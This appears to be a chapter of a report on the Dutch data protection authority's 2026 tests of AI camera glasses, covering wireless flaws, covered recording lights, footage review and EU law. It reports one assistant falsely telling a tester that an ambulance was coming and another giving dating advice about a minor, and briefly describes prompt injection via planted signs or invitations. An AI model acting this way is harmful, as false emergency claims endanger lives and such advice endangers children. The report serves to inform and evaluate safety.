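The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), examined six models of AI camera glasses. Most had a weakness similar to the one in Engadget's test, where stickers defeated the recording light on one brand. The AP also found poor wireless security and dangerous advice from the glasses. On 19 November 2026 it advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use.

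The AP chose six models on sale in the Netherlands and tested two of them at length in staged situations where someone's safety was at risk, according to Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026), which carries the regulator's announcement. The models cost from under 100 euros to over 500, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch tests find smart glasses privacy safeguards fail in practice*. The AP named no brands because it had tested only a sample, the news agency ANP reported in *Camerabril kan gevaarlijk zijn, waarschuwt privacywaakhond AP*.

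| Finding | Models affected |
| --- | --- |
| The recording light was hard to see and easy to cover | Nearly all |
| The camera kept filming with the light covered | Most |
| Someone nearby could connect, view recordings or operate the camera | Several |
| The assistant claimed that an ambulance was coming when nobody had called one | One |
| The assistant gave an adult advice on dating a minor | One |
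| The assistant made mistakes with medicine leaflets, weather warnings or toy safety | Number not given |

### Connecting from nearby

Camera glasses usually connect to the owner's phone over Bluetooth, a direct Wi-Fi link or both. In a secure design, the glasses accept a new phone only after the owner does something deliberate, such as holding down a button on the frame. Each time a phone connects after that, the glasses check that it is the one they paired with, and they encrypt what they send.

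At least one of these protections must have been missing or faulty in several of the models the AP tested, because a person nearby could connect without permission. In its announcement, the AP doesn't explain which protections failed, how close the attacker had to be or whether the wearer would have noticed.

These flaws would be easier for a stranger to exploit than the signature flaw in Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which required control of the owner's phone. Someone on the same train could be close enough to exploit them. The stored recordings may show the wearer's home or children, and someone else operating the camera could record the wearer typing a PIN.

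The findings show that an attacker within radio range (the sixth position in the table of attackers) can attack products sold in shops. None of the findings involves the language model, and the AP doesn't report that anyone could change the assistant's answers.

### An ambulance nobody had called

In one staged emergency, a tester asked the glasses how to resuscitate someone. One pair answered several times that an ambulance was on its way, although nobody had contacted the emergency services. According to Metro's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens test 6 AI-brillen* (2026), Monique Verdier, the AP's vice-chair, called this potentially fatal because a wearer who believes the answer won't call an ambulance.

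The AP doesn't explain the mistake, but it may come from the model's training texts. People who give resuscitation advice in those texts often add that help is coming, so the model is likely to write the same, even without a working connection to the emergency services. If that is the cause, a more accurate model might make the mistake less often, but it would be safer to have program code report on calls, as with the calendar actions discussed earlier.

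Accounts of the dating test differ slightly. ANP reported that a tester showed the glasses an AI-generated picture of a young girl and said he wanted a date, and the assistant gave him tips. When he stressed that the age difference was rather large, the assistant advised him to ask how old she was, and the testers stopped there. Metro reported that the assistant gave this advice once the testers mentioned the girl's age. Verdier said the assistant should have refused from the start.

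If ANP's description is complete, the picture was the main evidence of the girl's age, and the wording of the request sounded harmless. The assistant may have answered the request without connecting it to what the camera showed. The Ray-Ban Meta assistant made a similar mistake in a laboratory test when it explained how to wash a set of dishes that had a phone among them. A safety check of the transcript alone would miss both cases.

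According to ANP, one pair of glasses gave the dating advice and another reported a nonexistent ambulance. If these were the two models tested at length, each made at least one serious mistake.

The remaining errors involved information that people might well ask glasses to read. In some answers, the glasses misstated medicine leaflets or misinterpreted extreme weather warnings, and in a test with toys for young children, the assistant didn't follow the safety warnings. The AP also noted that the glasses could sound convincing when they were wrong.

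### Recording lights

Most of the Dutch models kept filming under tape, although according to their makers they shouldn't have been able to.

Hamburg's data protection regulator used stickers and certain paints to get past the sensor that detects whether the recording light on Ray-Ban Meta glasses is covered, according to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*. The glasses checked for a cover only when a video started, so a wearer could begin filming and then cover the light. Meta's later software fix is meant to prevent this.

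Consumentenbond, the Dutch consumers' association, found in September 2026 that Meta's updates had failed to prevent covert filming, according to IamExpat's *AI glasses could put people's lives at risk, Dutch authorities warn*. The association then called for a European ban on the glasses in their current form, as IO+'s *Consumer Association warns* (2026) reported. Meta has said that wearers can't disable the light. That may be true of the electronics, but the light doesn't alert bystanders if a sticker covers it.

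In October the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, issued a statement on what an adequate light should do. According to Biometric Update, people in the camera's view should be able to notice the light in different lighting conditions. It should stay on long enough for them to understand that the camera is capturing them, including when the picture is only for an AI assistant. Recording should be impossible while something covers the light.

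Most of the models the Dutch regulator tested fail the last of these requirements. Newer Meta glasses don't fully meet an earlier one, because their light stays off when the assistant uses the camera to answer a question. Meta says this is because the picture isn't saved to the wearer's gallery. A bystander might see little difference, since the picture still leaves the glasses and a company's model analyses it.

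According to ID.nl's *AI-camerabril kopen?*, bystanders with an Android phone can already try to detect glasses by their radio signals with an app called Nearby Glasses, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

### From the glasses to a contractor's screen

The AI functions in the Dutch tests sent pictures and sound to external servers, mostly outside the European Union. The AP found that users didn't get enough information about which models processed their data or which companies received it. This also matters for security, because owners who don't know which model their glasses use can't find out how well it resists prompt injection. They also may not learn of a breach if they don't know that the affected company has their data.

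People as well as software may see the footage. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers at a subcontractor in Kenya had viewed intimate recordings from Meta's glasses. According to *Eyes Wide Open?* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the workers labelled footage to train Meta's models and told the newspapers that they routinely saw wearers in bathrooms and bedrooms. In passages from the newspapers' article that Giacomo (2026) quoted on a mailing list, workers also described bank cards that wearers had filmed by mistake, and one said that people may "not even know what they are recording."

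Meta answered that its privacy notice tells users that people may review their material. Heise online's *Meta Ray-Bans* reported that this didn't satisfy Britain's data protection regulator, which criticised Meta for advertising the glasses as giving users control over their data and said providers must explain very clearly what they collect and how they use it. The notice also doesn't help the other people in the picture, because they never saw it.

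At the Amsterdam hearing described below, Meta's lawyer denied that the company uses recordings from glasses in Europe to train AI. That denial leaves open whether staff review the recordings for other purposes. The Swedish report is based on the workers' accounts and doesn't establish what share of recordings reached them or how many came from Europe.

Human review also creates a security risk that better models wouldn't remove. A contractor, or someone who breaks into the contractor's systems, could copy footage without manipulating the assistant or touching the glasses.

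### What six unnamed models can show

The AP's tests are good evidence that faulty products are on sale, because one device that accepts a stranger's connection is enough to prove that. They are much weaker evidence of how common the faults are. The AP reported the wireless flaw in "several" models but did not publish the number. If it was exactly three of the six, a 95% confidence interval for the share of all models with the flaw would run from about 12% to 88%, even if the AP had picked the models at random. The wide price range also suggests a varied group, and the expensive glasses may have done better than the cheap ones.

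The results for advice are weaker still. The AP's announcement doesn't give the number of questions, so "several times" could mean three answers out of three or three out of fifty. It also doesn't compare the glasses with a phone assistant asked the same questions, so readers can't tell whether the glasses add any risk or only repeat the mistakes of the model behind them.

The published findings include no deliberate attacks on the model, such as planting a sign, playing a hidden command or sending a hostile message. The advice results therefore describe how the glasses fail without an attacker. With proper counts, they could serve as the baseline that the studies of printed signs lacked.

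Because the AP withheld the brands, buyers can't avoid the worst models, and owners don't know whether to stop using theirs. The AP's reason, that a sample isn't a product ranking, is fair for the lights and the advice. The wireless flaws are different because security researchers usually tell the maker first, allow time for a repair and then name the product, so that owners know which update they need. Outsiders can't check whether any of the flaws in the tested models have been fixed.

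None of the results can be attributed to Meta because, as Biometric Update points out, the AP never said Meta's glasses were among the six. UNN's *regulator in the Netherlands urged people not to buy AI-powered smart glasses*, which relays a Reuters report, lists TCL's RayNeo, Rokid and HTC among the other brands on the Dutch market. Meta said it was considering a response. The other three companies hadn't replied when the report appeared, because the questions reached them outside working hours.

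### People who can't see well

The strongest argument against the AP's advice is that camera glasses can help people with impaired vision, who benefit from them most. A study in JAMA Ophthalmology found that smart glasses could help people with low vision read words and identify objects, according to AAP's *Through the looking glass*. The data protection authorities of the G7 countries add in CNIL's *G7 APD compendium des approches sur les lunettes connectées* (2026) that glasses can enhance the remaining sight of people who have lost their peripheral vision and alert them to hazards. Meta also stresses such uses, according to 24 Chasa's *Не купувайте смарт очила*.

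The regulator's position isn't entirely consistent. In its announcement, it advises against buying the glasses for general use but says they can be valuable for people who see or read poorly. Verdier, however, told Metro that the glasses suit nobody, not even people with poor sight, because the safety risks are too great. She urged makers to improve them together with organisations that know what these users need.

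Verdier is right that a wrong answer is more dangerous for someone who can't check it. But the glasses should be compared with the help that person would otherwise have. They are clearly worse than a pharmacist who reads the leaflet aloud, but giving them up gains little if the alternative is a phone app that makes the same mistakes. The AP published no error rates that would allow this comparison. Until such figures are available, it is reasonable to judge each use by the harm a mistake could do. Misreading a dose, which can put someone in hospital, is far more serious than misreading a menu.

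The wireless flaws involve no such trade-off. Letting strangers operate the camera doesn't help a blind wearer, and fixing the flaws wouldn't remove any useful function.

### Who answers for the data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. It exempts purely personal or household use. Poland's regulator, UODO, explains in *Inteligentne okulary* (2026) that people who film with smart glasses for their own use fall outside the GDPR, while those who use other people's data for anything else are responsible for it. The AP is sterner, warning that filming bystanders is almost always forbidden. But it also accepts some exceptions for personal use, which end once the wearer shares or publishes the pictures, according to Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers camerabril*.

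In its October statement, the EDPB says that a maker, app provider or AI service can be a controller in its own right, and that the wearer's household exemption doesn't automatically extend to it. The board's example is an AI provider that analyses a camera picture with other people in it. A tourist who asks her glasses about a cathedral may therefore have no GDPR obligations to the people in the picture, but the company that processes it has to justify doing so.

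EDPB statements guide national regulators but aren't binding in the way a law is. In *Toezichthouder laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's, gluurbrillen op de markt* (2026), the digital rights group Bits of Freedom argues that the AP should use its existing powers to enforce privacy law and get the glasses off the market, and leave product reviews to consumer magazines.

That criticism is only partly fair. The AP can fine companies for unlawful processing, but according to UNN it can't ban the glasses outright, because that power belongs to the product safety authorities. It could still open cases against the makers whose devices exposed recordings, and a fine would probably influence them more than general advice to shoppers. The AP hasn't ruled out a ban, but it told ANP that any ban would have to be legally sound, workable and proportionate, and take account of blind and partially sighted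 people.

### Device security law and prompt injection

Three further sets of EU rules apply to the device or the AI inside it.

| Rules | Main duties for camera glasses | From when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radio Equipment Directive, cybersecurity requirements | Safeguards for personal data and privacy | 1 August 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting | 11 September 2026 |
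| Cyber Resilience Act | Protection against unauthorised access and manipulation, and security updates | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, all systems that talk to people | Telling users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy, robustness and resistance to attack | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type |

The radio equipment rules are the most relevant to the flaws that the AP found. They cover wearables that process personal data, and glasses that let a stranger view the wearer's recordings seem unlikely to comply. The rules apply to devices placed on the market since August 2025, so older stock may be exempt. The Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers to keep fixing such flaws after the sale, normally for at least five years.

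None of these laws mentions prompt injection by name. The AI Act comes closest, because it requires high-risk systems to withstand inputs designed to make a model err. A general assistant that describes a street or reads a menu isn't normally high-risk, so its maker usually wouldn't have to protect it under this rule against a poster written to mislead it. Adding face recognition could change the classification. The AI Act also requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attacks, but that duty doesn't extend to the finished glasses.

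The Cyber Resilience Act is likely to matter more for ordinary glasses. From December 2027, makers must protect data and commands against manipulation that the user hasn't authorised. An invitation that makes an assistant copy private meetings fits that description fairly well. A sign that makes it describe stairs as flat ground is harder to classify, since nobody has altered stored data or issued a command to another program. The law also covers remote processing that the maker designed or commissioned as part of the product, but it is less clear how far a small brand is responsible for another company's model that it merely connects to.

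The GDPR could also apply when an injection exposes personal data, because controllers must provide security suited to the risk. But it wouldn't cover a false answer that exposes no personal data. So rules written with such attacks in mind currently give little protection to a wearer whom a planted notice sends towards a staircase.

### The Amsterdam hearing

Consumentenbond sued Meta in October 2026. As de Witte (2026) explained in *Consumentenbond start rechtszaak tegen Meta om camerabril*, the association wants Meta to change the glasses and their default settings within two weeks of a ruling in its favour and to stop processing data unlawfully for AI. If Meta can't make the glasses lawful, the association wants a ban on sales, with an exception for medical need. Two foundations, Offlimits and The Firewall, brought their own claims for a ban.

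The Amsterdam District Court heard the cases together on 26 November. Offlimits' lawyer described secret filming in changing rooms, hospitals and playgrounds, according to Reuters' *Klage gegen Metas KI-Brille wegen Datenschutzbedenken* (2026). The claimants asked for penalties of 100,000 euros per violation per day, up to a total of 100 million euros.

Meta's lawyer replied that the demands would harm lawful users and amount to a product recall, while rival glasses stayed on sale. He also argued that a manufacturer can't be responsible for every case of deliberate misuse. Cybernews' *Dutch group sues Meta after it refuses to alter its "spy glasses"* reported that Alex Himel, who heads Meta's wearables business, had earlier compared the protests to the uproar over the first camera phones. The comparison has some force, since people did get used to camera phones, but someone wearing the glasses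 can film just by looking, without holding up a device as phone users generally must.

The misuse argument is also no answer to the claim that recognisable faces reach Meta's own servers. *Camerabril stuurt ongefilterde foto's naar Meta* (Kulche, 2026), whose author works for Consumentenbond, reports that Meta repeated in court that the glasses remove faces before sending photos, while Consumentenbond submitted its contrary test results as evidence. Both accounts could be true only if they describe different software versions or functions. An independent expert could settle the matter by examining what the glasses and the phone transmit.

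The case was undecided in early December, and the court is due to rule by 24 December. These are summary proceedings, which lead to a quick, provisional decision, so a full trial could reach a different result. A ban would apply only in the Netherlands. Germany's federation of consumer organisations has also announced legal action, and the Dutch retailers Hans Anders and Wehkamp stopped selling Meta's glasses in October. The claims described by de Witte and Reuters all concern privacy, so even if the claimants win on every point, no maker would have to fix an open wireless connection or an assistant that mentions nonexistent ambulances.
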